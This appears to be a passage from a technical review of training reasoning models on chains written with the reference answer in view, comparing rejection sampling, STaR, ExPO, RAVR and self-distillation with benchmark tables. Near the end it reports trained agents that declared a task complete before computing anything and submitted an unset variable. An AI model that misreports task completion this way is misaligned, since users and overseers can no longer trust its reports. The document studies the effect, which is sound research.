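For each mathematics problem, Qwen3-8B wrote two chains from the problem alone and two from a prompt that also gave the reference answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. For the 935 problems with at least one correct chain of each kind, the researchers kept the first correct chain of each. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the chains written without the answer and another on the chains written with it. Each copy made a single pass through its chains in batches of 48, or about 20 updates.

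Both training sets condition on the answer. If the model writes a chain without seeing the answer and the chain passes the filter, then by Bayes' rule it is a sample from the posterior, p(z | x, y). The experiment therefore compares exact conditioning with prompting. Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to training on chains from p(z | x, y) instead of p(z | x), but their harmless chains also come from p(z | x, y). If conditioning on the answer were the problem, both copies of the model should have got worse.

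The table gives average accuracy over three training runs. MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH, and Minerva is a set of university-level science problems.

| Test | Trained on answer-blind chains | Trained on hinted chains | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

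Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so fine-tuning on the answer-blind chains left its score about the same. Fine-tuning on the hinted chains lowered the score by 15.6 to 16.6 points in every run. The drop was zero on the easiest of the five MATH-500 levels and about 20 points on the two hardest. The three AIME runs also agreed closely, although AIME has only 60 problems. On GSM8K, the error rate roughly doubled, from 4.6% to 9.5%.

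Qwen3-8B had almost nothing to gain from either set of chains, so the experiment is a good test of whether hinted chains can damage a strong model. It provides little evidence about whether they could help a weak model more than they hurt it.

### Shorter chains and unfinished answers

The hinted chains were shorter, with a median of about 18,200 characters against 24,700 for the answer-blind chains. To test whether length caused the penalty, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind chain to the length of the hinted chain for the same problem, kept the correct answer, and trained on the result. The model scored 95.0%, so length doesn't explain the penalty. Cutting a chain short could remove steps that its answer depends on, leaving a chain like the pasted truck chain. If so, incomplete chains in the model's own exploratory style did far less harm than complete ones written towards an answer.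 Puduppully and colleagues' results with shuffled chains also showed that a chain's value for training is distinct from its validity.

The model trained on hinted chains gave no usable answer within its token limit on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, against 0.4% for the other model. On problems where both models finished, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. Although it had trained on the shorter chains, it wrote chains about 29% longer when tested. Lee and colleagues think it kept writing without converging because it was never trained to look for an unknown answer.

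### Stating the answer early

Qwen3-8B's chains stated the answer near the start more often when the model was given it. Lee and colleagues measure this with an early-answer rate, the share of chains that state the reference answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. A truck chain that opens by noting that the total should be 275 km would count. The rate was 47.4% for the hinted chains and 26.6% for the answer-blind ones. With the cut-off at 5%, the rates were 41.9% and 13.3%.

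The answer-blind rate is above zero because a model can solve an easy problem quickly and spend the rest of the chain checking, and because a small number can appear early by coincidence.

Fine-tuning on hinted chains passed on some of their tendency to state the answer early. On MATH-500, with no answer in the prompt, the model trained on hinted chains stated its final answer early in 48.7% of chains, compared with 36.5% for the model trained on answer-blind chains and 38.7% for the untrained model. The gap was still 9.4 points on problems that all three solved. Part of the gap arises because "early" means within the first fifth of a chain, which is more text in a longer chain. Using a fixed number of characters instead reduces the gap on those problems to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

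To test whether early answers cause bad training results or are only correlated with them, Lee and colleagues split the 935 hinted chains into those that stated the answer early and the rest, and trained a separate model on each group. Early answers are more common on some problems than others, so the researchers also trained two models on the answer-blind chains for the same two groups of problems. These are the MATH-500 scores from one run.

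| Group of problems | Trained on hinted chains | Trained on answer-blind chains | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 438 where the hinted chain states the answer early | 64.2% | 94.0% | 29.8 |
| 497 where it doesn't | 86.2% | 94.8% | 8.6 |

The early-answer chains did about three and a half times as much damage as the others, and the difference between the two penalties averaged 16.9 points over three runs. The answer-blind scores are nearly equal, so the problems themselves don't explain this difference. Short chains don't explain it either, because the early-answer chains were the longer group. Dropping them from a training set would be easy but would only partly fix the problem, because the remaining chains still lower the score by 8.6 points.

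In the last and most precise of these tests, the researchers deleted only the line that first stated the answer in each of the 438 early-answer chains, then trained again. That line was typically about 300 characters, or 1.4% of the text. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, which closed 83% of the gap to the answer-blind chains.

One line may have such a surprisingly large effect because it teaches the model to state an answer before working it out, as when a training chain gives "275" after two sentences that don't lead there. When tested, the model has no answer to copy, so it guesses and may spend the rest of the chain trying to justify the guess. This would also explain the chains that never finish. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their observation that the model had stated its answer early in 74.2% of its wrong chains and 44.7% of its right ones.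 Hard problems alone could produce some of that difference.

### The wording of the request

The harmful prompt included the answer and an instruction to write a chain that reaches it. To separate their effects, Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed the instruction.

| Instruction, with the answer always visible | MATH-500 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
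| Derive the solution from scratch and state the answer only at the end | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| Neutral, "final check" | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Neutral, "out of band" | 94.3% | 0.7 |

The names of the two neutral prompts suggest that one offered the answer for checking the result and the other kept it separate from the task. Neither included an instruction to reason towards the answer. By this measure, seeing the answer lowers the score by about one point, and the request to reach it lowers the score by about fifteen. The penalties for the neutral prompts may be slightly too low, because those models were trained under a more memory-efficient set-up. An answer-blind model scored 96.2% in a single run of that set-up, which would put both penalties nearer two points. The request would still account for most of the harm.

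Peng and colleagues tried a similar remedy and found that it hardly worked. They trained models on hinted chains for 100,000 chatbot queries, then tested them on AIME 2025.

| Training chains | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| Answer shown, no further instruction | 33.3% | 56.7% |
| Told not to reveal the answer until the end | 35.0% | 52.5% |
| Told so more sternly | 33.3% | 49.2% |
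| Abstract plan first | 40.0% | 56.7% |

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The instruction that worked for Lee and colleagues told the model to derive the solution, while the one used by Peng and colleagues mainly told it to hide something. A whole reply to a user also can't be derived the way a numerical answer such as 275 can. None of the models in the table was trained on answer-blind chains for the same queries, so the table doesn't show how much of the large fall on AIME was due to hints. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the training data, which contained little competition mathematics.

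A smaller comparison, with 16,000 queries, did include answer-blind chains. Training on ordinary answer-blind chains gave a score of 45.2 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, and picking the best of three chains raised it to 46.7. Chains written with the answer in view gave 44.0. Chains written from an abstract plan gave 48.2, or 55.1 when a specially trained model wrote them. The answer was still in the prompt for both sets of plan-based chains, so a hinted chain can be better training material than an answer-blind one, at least for chat.

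These results are evidence against the prompt wording in some recent pipelines. *SkillFactory* (2025) gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the correct answer to problems that are too hard for it, and warns that it will lose marks for mentioning the hint. The prompt suggests that the model write "this does not feel right... maybe I should try again" and then reason towards the hinted answer. A filter removes any response that contains the word "hint". These measures may well keep the answer out of the opening lines, which would help. But the prompt still has the model reason towards a known answer and express doubt that it may have no reason to feel.

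### Hints for failed problems only

In the main experiment, the model had already solved every problem without hints, so nobody would have needed the hinted chains. STaR uses hints only on problems the model has failed. Lee and colleagues did the same with two models, adding hinted chains for the failed problems to the answer-blind chains for the rest.

| Model | Untrained | Answer-blind chains only | With hinted chains added | Hinted share of chains |
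|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2% | 95.2% | 91.2% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.6% | 92.2% | 90.7% | 27.6% |

Adding the rescued problems instead of discarding them made the two models worse by 4.0 and 1.5 points. The losses are smaller than the share of hinted chains would suggest. If harm rose in proportion to that share, Qwen3-8B would have lost 45.8% of 16.2 points, or 7.4 points. Lee and colleagues think the rescued problems also taught the model something new.

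The Qwen3-8B figure seems to come from one run, and the second loss is small enough to treat with caution. A useful follow-up would be to rescue the failed problems with one of the neutral prompts. If new problems do help, and the neutral prompt lowers the score by only a point or two, the benefit could outweigh the loss.

In *HEAL* (2026), the teacher model first attempts the problem alone. If it fails, a program looks for the point where the model's uncertainty about its next token changes sharply, keeps everything the model wrote up to there, and supplies a hint only near that point. The model therefore writes the opening of the chain without the answer, so the chain can't begin by stating it unless that point comes very early. *HEAL* reports consistent gains over strong versions of rejection sampling. This is evidence against the claim that rescued chains always do harm, but the method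 changes too much at once to show which part helps.

### Predicting the damage

Measuring the early-answer rate requires no training. One has a model write some chains with the answer and some without, then compares the two rates. Lee and colleagues did this for eight reasoning models, then trained each one on its own chains. The scores are for MATH-500.

| Model | Rise in early-answer rate | Untrained | Answer-blind chains | Hinted chains | Penalty |
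|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 |
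| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 |

The rise in the early-answer rate correlates with the penalty at 0.96. For four of the models, the researchers wrote down predictions before they had training results: 24.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 17.4 for Nemotron, 10.1 for GLM and 7.5 for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. All four were slightly too low, but only the one for Qwen3-1.7B missed by more than about two points.

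The correlation is based on only eight models, and six of the rows each come from a single training run. The researchers also left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise. The fit predicted that it would lose 47 points, but both copies of the model got stuck in loops and scored below 5%, so the prediction could not be meaningfully tested. The correlation is still 0.91 after controlling for accuracy before training, which matters because stronger models also tended to lose more.

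Training on answer-blind chains can also do harm, as the last row of the table shows. It lowered that DeepSeek model's score by 12 points, far more than the hints did. The model's penalty of 1.2 is small because the two kinds of chain were almost equally harmful to it.

The damage also occurs when a model is trained on another model's chains. Training Qwen3-8B on Nemotron's hinted chains lowered its score by 14.8 points compared with training on Nemotron's answer-blind chains, and GLM's hinted chains lowered it by 10.2. When the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B was trained on Qwen3-8B's chains, the average drop was 6.9 points, but the drops in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0, so that average means little.

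The result was similar in programming, where the "answer" was a reference program and the filter kept any chain whose code passed the tests. Training on hinted chains lowered the pass rate on one benchmark, MBPP+, from 68.3% to 58.8%. The hinted chains quoted a piece of the reference program early in the reasoning 13.0% of the time, ten times as often as the answer-blind ones.

### Showing the answer every time

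Lee, Kveton and colleagues, a separate group with a different Lee, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They treat the chain as missing data and use expectation maximisation, which alternates between filling in the missing data and retraining the model on the result. They compare rejection sampling and STaR with their own method, prompt posterior sampling, which puts the answer in every prompt and then filters the chains by their final answers.

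The first version of their paper, from December 2025, tested these methods on three multiple-choice sets, ARC, MMLU and OpenBookQA, and found that prompt posterior sampling worked best. The revised version, from January 2026, replaces those tests with predicting human ratings. In HelpSteer2, people rated chatbot replies from 0 to 4 on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. In Summarize from Feedback, they rated summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities. The model had to write a short evaluation and then predict the person's score. The hint was an instruction to evaluate the response as if it had that score.

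Five Llama and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each went through five rounds of training, with 2,000 examples per quality. The table shows each method's best score, averaged over all models and qualities.

| Method | HelpSteer2 | Summarize from Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.9% | 13.2% |
| Rejection sampling, one attempt | 34.4% | 18.0% |
| STaR | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| Prompt posterior sampling | 51.7% | 45.2% |

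Prompt posterior sampling had a small but consistent lead over STaR, winning 22 of the 25 comparisons on HelpSteer2 and 15 of the 20 on summaries. It also used fewer chains. With half as much training data, though, it fell behind STaR on three of the five HelpSteer2 qualities in the one model tested.

The wide gap is between the two methods that show the model the answer and rejection sampling, which doesn't. Rejection sampling was at a disadvantage here because the untrained models scored close to chance, which is 20% on the first task and 14% on the second. With a single attempt, most examples gave them nothing to learn from. In a further test with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, allowing five attempts raised rejection sampling's score on verbosity from 42.8% to 58.4%, almost level with prompt posterior sampling at 59.0%. The extra attempts made little difference on correctness, where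 rejection sampling stayed at 27.9%, compared with 43.9% for prompt posterior sampling.

Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with reasoning. Every hinted chain ends in the human score, so the model also learns how often people give each score. On the coherence of summaries, the five models scored between 5% and 17% before training and between 73% and 77% after training with prompt posterior sampling. The smallest then did better than three of the four larger ones. Models of such different ability would score this similarly if most summaries had the same human score and the models had learned to give it. Rejection sampling can't teach this as easily, because it keeps only the scores that the model already guesses. Training a model on the scores without any chains would show how much of the gain could be due to reasoning.

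### Why the results differ

Lee, Kveton and colleagues chose rating tasks partly because they didn't expect a final answer to help much in complex mathematics, which they leave for future work. The two groups therefore don't contradict each other on any shared test. It would still be useful to know what determines whether hinted chains help.

One candidate is the difference between choosing an option and deriving an answer. Lee and colleagues tested their two Qwen3-8B models on multiple-choice questions and found no clear penalty. The answer-blind and hinted models scored 54.8% and 54.0% on MMLU, and 37.6% and 40.2% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. This is weak support for the idea because both models had trained on mathematics. The test therefore measures whether damage from mathematical chains spreads to multiple-choice questions, not the effect of training on hinted chains for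 such questions. The scores are also low. The untrained model got 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond, whereas Peng and colleagues report 58.1% for Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode. If the lower score came from a set-up that limited the model's reasoning, damage to long reasoning might not have shown up.

Chain length is another possible explanation, though so far only a conjecture. The evaluations of chatbot replies were about 100 words long, while a typical chain in the mathematical experiment ran to thousands. If a short chain states its conclusion at the start, little can go wrong afterwards, and a model that writes 100 words is unlikely to run out of tokens. The length-matched control doesn't settle this, because even the shortened mathematical chains were very long. A proper test would be to train a model on short hinted solutions to word problems, which need only a few lines of derivation.

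The effect of the starting model's strength has been partly tested. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B began at 79.6% on MATH-500. Training on hinted chains raised it to 82.4%, while training on answer-blind chains raised it to 89.7%. Hinted chains can therefore improve a weaker model rather than harm it, yet still be the worse choice. But this model could already solve most problems unaided. The rating models mostly couldn't, and a model that almost never succeeds produces almost no answer-blind chains to train on. STaR's early results with GPT-J on long addition also fit this description.

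A fourth possibility is that the answer adds information in one kind of task but not the other. The truck's 275 km follows from the numbers in the problem, so a good solver doesn't need to be given it. A stranger's rating of a summary doesn't follow from the summary and the rubric, so the score gives the model information it couldn't have worked out. There may be no valid derivation of a 5 instead of a 6, only better and worse reasons for it, and in that case writing towards the score is close to what the task requires. Lee, Kveton and colleagues give a similar reason for choosing these tasks. The effect of wording weakly supports this explanation. In their experiments, telling the model to evaluate the response as if it had the given score worked better than stating the score on three of five qualities, whereas in mathematics the request to reach the answer caused nearly all the harm. No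 one has varied the kind of answer while holding the rest of the method fixed.

None of these explanations accounts for the result from Zhou and colleagues. Their answer-conditioned guide improved a model's scores on competition mathematics, where the chains were long and the answers followed from the question. Their method differs in ways that should protect it. The guide receives the answer between two markers after the question and isn't prompted to justify it. It is trained on chains written without the answer, and the importance weights favour chains that the question-only model might have produced. A chain that states 275 in its second sentence would get less weight, because a model without the answer would rarely generate that sentence. This could plausibly explain the different result, but their experiments didn't isolate its effect.

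## Answer-conditioned guides in reinforcement learning and self-distillation

Reinforcement learning normally uses the reference answer only to grade a model's attempts. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answer-blind chains for each question, and each chain gets a reward r of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then works out each chain's advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r + ε),

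where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes chains with positive advantages more probable and chains with negative ones less probable.

If a model makes eight attempts at the truck problem and one is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful chain therefore has an advantage of 2.65, and each failed chain has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean of zero, so every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. A chain that found 5.5 hours but made a mistake in the last multiplication gets the same advantage as one that multiplied the hours.

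Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExPO* that the result can be worse than no learning. (This is not the Zhou who worked on *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*.) GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When every attempt in a group fails, that penalty is the only term left, so the update pulls the model back towards its starting point.

### ExPO: adding self-explanations

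ExPO shows the model the question and the reference answer, has it write an explanation, and then trains it to write that explanation from the question alone. This is close to rationalisation in STaR, but applied in reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues add two conditions for deciding which chains are worth training on, both relative to the other chains available for the same question.

1. The current model should be fairly likely to write the chain when it sees only the question.
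2. The chain should make the reference answer more probable than the model's own chains do.

The second condition can rank chains that all led to wrong answers. For example, a chain for the truck problem that stops at "5.5 × 50" makes the correct answer, 275, likely, even if the model then answered 265.

Human-written solutions usually meet the second condition but not the first. For 9!/8!, the human solution cancels the terms in one line, whereas the model's explanation defines a factorial, writes 9! as 9 × 8!, and divides. The question-only model was much more likely to write such explanations than to write the human solutions. GPT-4o also found more correct steps in the explanations than in the model's ordinary chains.

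The theoretical case for the first condition is weak. Zhou and colleagues estimate how much one training step on a chain raises the expected reward, and split the gain into the effect on that chain and the effect on all other chains. The effect on the chain itself is proportional to its probability. They treat the effect on other chains as negligible, but this includes chains for every other question, so without it a model could never improve on a test set. For the second condition, they prove the same inequality as RAVR's theorem, with the same limitation.

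The experiments are more persuasive. One version of ExPO uses DPO, which trains on pairs of chains and raises the probability of the preferred chain relative to the rejected one. The preferred chain was either a self-explanation or a human solution, and the rejected one was an ordinary chain. The eight comparisons covered two models with 3 billion parameters, two datasets (GSM8K and MATH) and two training schedules. Self-explanations gave better results in seven of them, by 7 to 11 points. Human solutions did better in the eighth, by 3.4 points, although the paper says self-explanations were consistently better.

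The other version adds the term β log p(z, y | x) to the GRPO objective, where z is the self-explanation and β sets the term's weight. This term still produces an update when all the model's own attempts fail. The table shows how many MATH test problems Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved at least once in the given number of tries, at the three hardest of the five levels.

| Training | Tries | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
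|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 80% | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 77% | 39% | 2% |
| GRPO with human solutions | 4 | 83% | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO with self-explanations | 4 | 86% | 76% | 23% |

At level 5, the model trained with self-explanations solved more problems in four tries than the untrained model did in 128. Training could not have produced that result just by making the untrained model's usual successes more frequent. The trained model also couldn't have copied the answers, because the test problems came without them.

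The table doesn't show whether the steps are valid, because the scoring checked only final answers. The extra term also attaches the reference answer to whatever explanation the model wrote, so it would reinforce an invalid chain as readily as a valid one. Zhou and colleagues reply that the ordinary GRPO term still tests the model's own attempts, so the model can move away from poor explanations, and that developers could reduce β as training goes on. This may partly explain why ExPO avoided the large penalty that Lee and colleagues measured from copying hinted chains. The models also differed, since ExPO started from small ones that had no habits of long reasoning to damage.

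### RAVR: training the guide as well

ExPO's GRPO version has no term that rewards the model for explaining answers better. RAVR trains the answer-conditioned and question-only modes of one model together. Lin and colleagues start from an inequality that holds for any distribution q of answer-conditioned chains:

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[log p(y | x, z)] − KL(q ‖ p(z | x)).

The left side is the log-probability of the reference answer given only the question, which training should increase. The first term on the right is larger when the explanations make that answer likely. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the explanations from the chains the question-only mode would write. Shrinking it trains the question-only mode to reason more like the explanations and keeps the explanations close to what that mode can produce. The inequality holds for any q the prompt produces, so this part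 of RAVR doesn't require q to be the exact posterior, whereas the theorem does.

In practice, the reward for an explanation z is

R(z) = max(0, log p(y | x, z) − average of log p(y | x, z′)),

where the average runs over chains z′ that the model wrote from the question alone. Lin and colleagues measure each log-probability per token of the answer, after adding the words "The answer is" to the chain. If the average is −1.5 and an explanation raises the figure to −0.4, its reward is 1.1. If the explanation gives −2, its reward is zero. Explanations can therefore earn different rewards even when every answer-blind attempt fails. The algorithm also multiplies the KL term by R(z), so an explanation that is no better than the model's own chains has no pull on them. Ordinary question-only training continues alongside.

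The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B. The model was trained on CrossThink-QA for the GPQA-Diamond column and on 5,000 hard mathematics problems from DeepMath for the others. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every attempt fails.

| Method | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.46% | 20.00% | 23.30% | 55.00% | 50.00% |
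| GRPO | 34.97% | 26.67% | 21.46% | 67.03% | 56.99% |
| DAPO | 35.35% | 26.67% | 23.33% | 67.50% | 57.97% |
| RAVR | 40.91% | 29.17% | 22.71% | 69.69% | 58.43% |

RAVR beats DAPO by 5.56 points on GPQA-Diamond, or 11 of the 198 questions. It averages 45.0% on the four mathematics tests, only 1.1 points above DAPO. The larger lead on GPQA-Diamond makes sense if a known answer helps a model recall facts more than it helps it calculate.

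Some of the science gain may come from shorter reasoning. The untrained model scored below 25%, the expected score for random guessing among four options. Its chains averaged 6,948 tokens with a limit of 8,192, so many of them were probably cut off. RAVR's chains averaged 4,177 tokens and DAPO's 5,991. But GRPO scored six points lower than RAVR even though its chains were nearly as short.

Length is a bigger concern in the test on Qwen3-8B, where RAVR averaged 38.4% over five benchmarks and GRPO averaged 29.4%. Lin and colleagues limited these chains to 2,048 tokens, and RAVR scored only 19.6% on AIME 2024, far below what this model achieves with a higher limit. They suggest that RAVR may become more effective as the base model gets stronger, but the result may mostly show that RAVR is good at teaching brief reasoning. On Qwen3-4B, for which they mention no such tight limit, RAVR led GRPO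 by one point.

When Lin and colleagues removed the reward for good explanations, RAVR did worse than GRPO on both kinds of task. When they removed the KL term, RAVR still made slight gains in mathematics. They think the answer does little there beyond helping the model catch errors and avoid overthinking, so the model already reasons similarly with and without it.

After training with RAVR, the model wrote "wait" 13.0 times per response on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 14.8 times after GRPO. On AMC 2023, the figures were 13.6 and 16.9. Lin and colleagues interpret the lower counts as less dithering, but self-distillation researchers have come to see the same change as a warning sign.

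### Scoring the student's own chain

In on-policy self-distillation, which Siyan Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2026, the answer-conditioned model only scores chains that the student writes. The student is given only the question. The privileged teacher, usually a frozen copy of the same model, is also given extra information c and scores the student's chain token by token. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the method and describes one round as follows.

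1. The student writes a chain z from the question x.
2. At every position t, the teacher reads x, c and the student's text so far, and gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. The student's own probabilities at the same positions are collected in parallel.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher stays the same.

For a chain of n tokens, the loss is

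L = (1/n) Σ_t KL( p_T(· | x, c, z_<t) ‖ p_S(· | x, z_<t) ),

where z_<t is everything the student wrote before position t, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The original method also caps how much any single token in the vocabulary can add to the sum.

If the truck model is the student, it gives the multiplication sign a probability of 0.6 and the plus sign 0.4. A teacher that sees the worked solution might give the plus sign 0.9 and the multiplication sign 0.1. The loss at that position is 0.9 log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55 nats. The update raises the plus sign's probability whichever sign the student wrote, even if all eight of its attempts failed.

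Copying a teacher's chains, as in STaR, trains the student on text it might never have written. Here the student gets feedback on its own text, including what it wrote after a mistake. The feedback doesn't depend on the teacher finding the error, which Qiu and Agarwal found such teachers rarely do when asked. The teacher writes none of the training text, so it can't insert the answer early. Its probabilities can still push the student to state the answer too soon, because a teacher that has just read "275" may favour that number at points where the student has no grounds for it.

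The method generates far fewer tokens than GRPO. Robert and Qader compare its one chain of up to 1,024 tokens per problem with GRPO's eight chains of up to 16,000. Each training step still takes about twice as long, 20.6 seconds against 11.2 on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, so any saving in time must come from using fewer steps. Zhao and colleagues reported accuracy equal to or better than GRPO's. On AIME 2025, the score rose from 36.7% to 43.9% by step 50 but ended at 41.1%, which is a small difference on a test of 30 questions.

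### Teachers that stop hesitating

Before training, the teacher and student are the same model, so their predictions differ only because the teacher is given c (and because of any difference in their settings). The ratio p_T/p_S for a token measures how much more likely c makes that token. When c is a worked solution, it raises the probability of the numbers and connecting words it implies. It lowers the probability of "wait" and "maybe", since a model given the answer has less uncertainty to express. The student learns to use these words less too, but at test time it has to search for the answer without c.

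According to Robert and Qader, Simran Kaur and colleagues found that solution-informed teachers lowered the scores of models trained to think at length by up to 17% in relative terms, which would take a score of 60% to about 50%. The same information helped ordinary instruction-tuned models. Robert and Qader also cite Nicolicioiu and colleagues, who found that self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 tries from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became more reliable with its usual methods but lost some rarer ones, which is a poor tradeoff for a developer who plans to resample.

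The loss of hesitation may not be the whole cause. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on either short direct responses or long thinking ones, both sampled from the student, with the same teacher and references. Students trained on short responses improved, while those trained on long ones fell below the untrained model. The teacher lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "check" in both cases, so this alone can't explain the opposite outcomes.

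Zhang and colleagues also removed or reduced the loss at these words. Accuracy didn't improve, and the student's use of the words changed by about 1% at most. They ran this test only with short responses, where training was already helping, so it doesn't show whether the same change would help a thinking model.

### Learning an average

A student can only learn to respond to what it can see. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, work out what this means for the loss above. Let q_c be the teacher's next-token distribution given hidden information c, and let q̄ be the average of q_c over all the values c might take, given the text the student has in front of it. For any student distribution π,

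average of KL(q_c ‖ π) = average of KL(q_c ‖ q̄) + average of KL(q̄ ‖ π).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the student, so training can reduce only the second, which is smallest when the student equals q̄.

Averaging is sometimes harmless. Suppose half of the teacher's worked solutions for the truck problem add the hours and half add the distances. Once the speed has been written, the teacher's most likely next token differs between the two kinds of solution. The student learns to write each token about half the time, and both lead to valid chains.

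In other cases the average contains nothing useful. Feng and colleagues prove this with a puzzle in which the student must write T binary digits, and a checker accepts them only if they are all the same. The student picks each digit by a fair coin toss, so it succeeds with probability 2/2^T, or one time in 512 for ten digits.

The teacher is given the student's finished attempt and recommends its last digit at every position. Used on its own, this teacher always succeeds, because it would write the same digit ten times. But the student learns nothing from it. Suppose the student's attempt begins 0, 0, 0. The final digit comes from a separate coin toss, so half of all attempts with this opening end in 0 and half end in 1. The teacher recommends 0 for the attempts that end in 0 and 1 for those that end in 1. The student's average target is therefore 50% for each digit, which is what it was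 already doing, and the same is true at every other position.

The student could solve this puzzle by repeating its first digit, but the teacher's recommendations never convey that rule, since they depend on a coin toss the student hasn't yet made.

The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Its hidden information also differs from a reference answer such as the truck's 275 km, which follows from the question. A perfectly capable student would therefore have nothing to average over. But a student that can't yet work out the total may treat this problem much like others with different totals, and the averaging problem then returns.

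Feng and colleagues designed PAST to avoid this problem. It trains the teacher as well as the student, and keeps the teacher's successful continuations close to what the student might write. Across three competition tests, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.4% with PAST and 42.8% with standard self-distillation. Showing the teacher the student's whole attempt without training the teacher added only 0.6 points, and training the teacher without showing it the attempt added 0.1. In a single run on a 4-billion-parameter model, PAST raised the average by just 0.8 points.

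A student that lacks the teacher's information can still learn the teacher's manner. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found this in agents that carry out tasks over many turns, as they report in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*. In one task, a teacher with instructions fetched a user's music recommendations, counted the artists and submitted the most frequent one. The trained student, which had no instructions, fetched playlists instead, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never given a value. In the worst case, the trained agents scored below the untrained model.

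In Su and colleagues' method, when most attempts at a task fail, another model writes a short instruction as a hint, and the agent tries again with the hint in its prompt. GRPO then trains on those attempts with the hint still in the prompt, whereas STaR deletes its hint, so the agent never has to imitate a better-informed copy of itself. Most of what the agent practises doesn't depend on the hint, since in 78% of successful hinted attempts the hint strongly influenced exactly one turn. Average scores were 7% to 58% higher, in relative terms, than with plain GRPO.

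### Answer, worked solution or hint?

The damage might depend on what information the teacher is given. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of information, using Qwen3 students of three sizes. For the truck problem, the named strategy might be "use a unit rate", the framing "distance at constant speed over two periods", and the category "arithmetic with rates". The scores are averages over three competition tests, using the best of eight checkpoints for each test.

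| What the teacher sees | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Worked solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Named strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Answer alone | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

For the two larger models, the best abstract hint beat the worked solution by 1.4 and 1.6 points, and the answer alone did about as well as the solution. For the smallest model, the solution worked best, and the answer alone scored 1.8 points lower. Most of these figures come from one run. When Tian and colleagues repeated the solution, framing and category conditions with three random seeds, the framing and category hints still beat the solution for the larger models, by an average of 0.3 to 1.0 points.

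A category of about 18 tokens, with no answer or steps, can match a full solution, possibly because much of the gain doesn't come from the information given to the teacher. Tian and colleagues' teacher worked in thinking mode while the student wrote short responses without it, so the student could learn thinking-mode habits from any teacher in that mode, informed or not. They didn't train a student with an uninformed teacher, but Zhang and colleagues did, using the same combination of modes. The table shows how many points Qwen3-1.7B gained over its untrained score.

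| What the teacher sees | Held-out problems | Three competition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Right answer alone | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Polished solution | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Complete reasoning trace | 2.4 | 2.3 |

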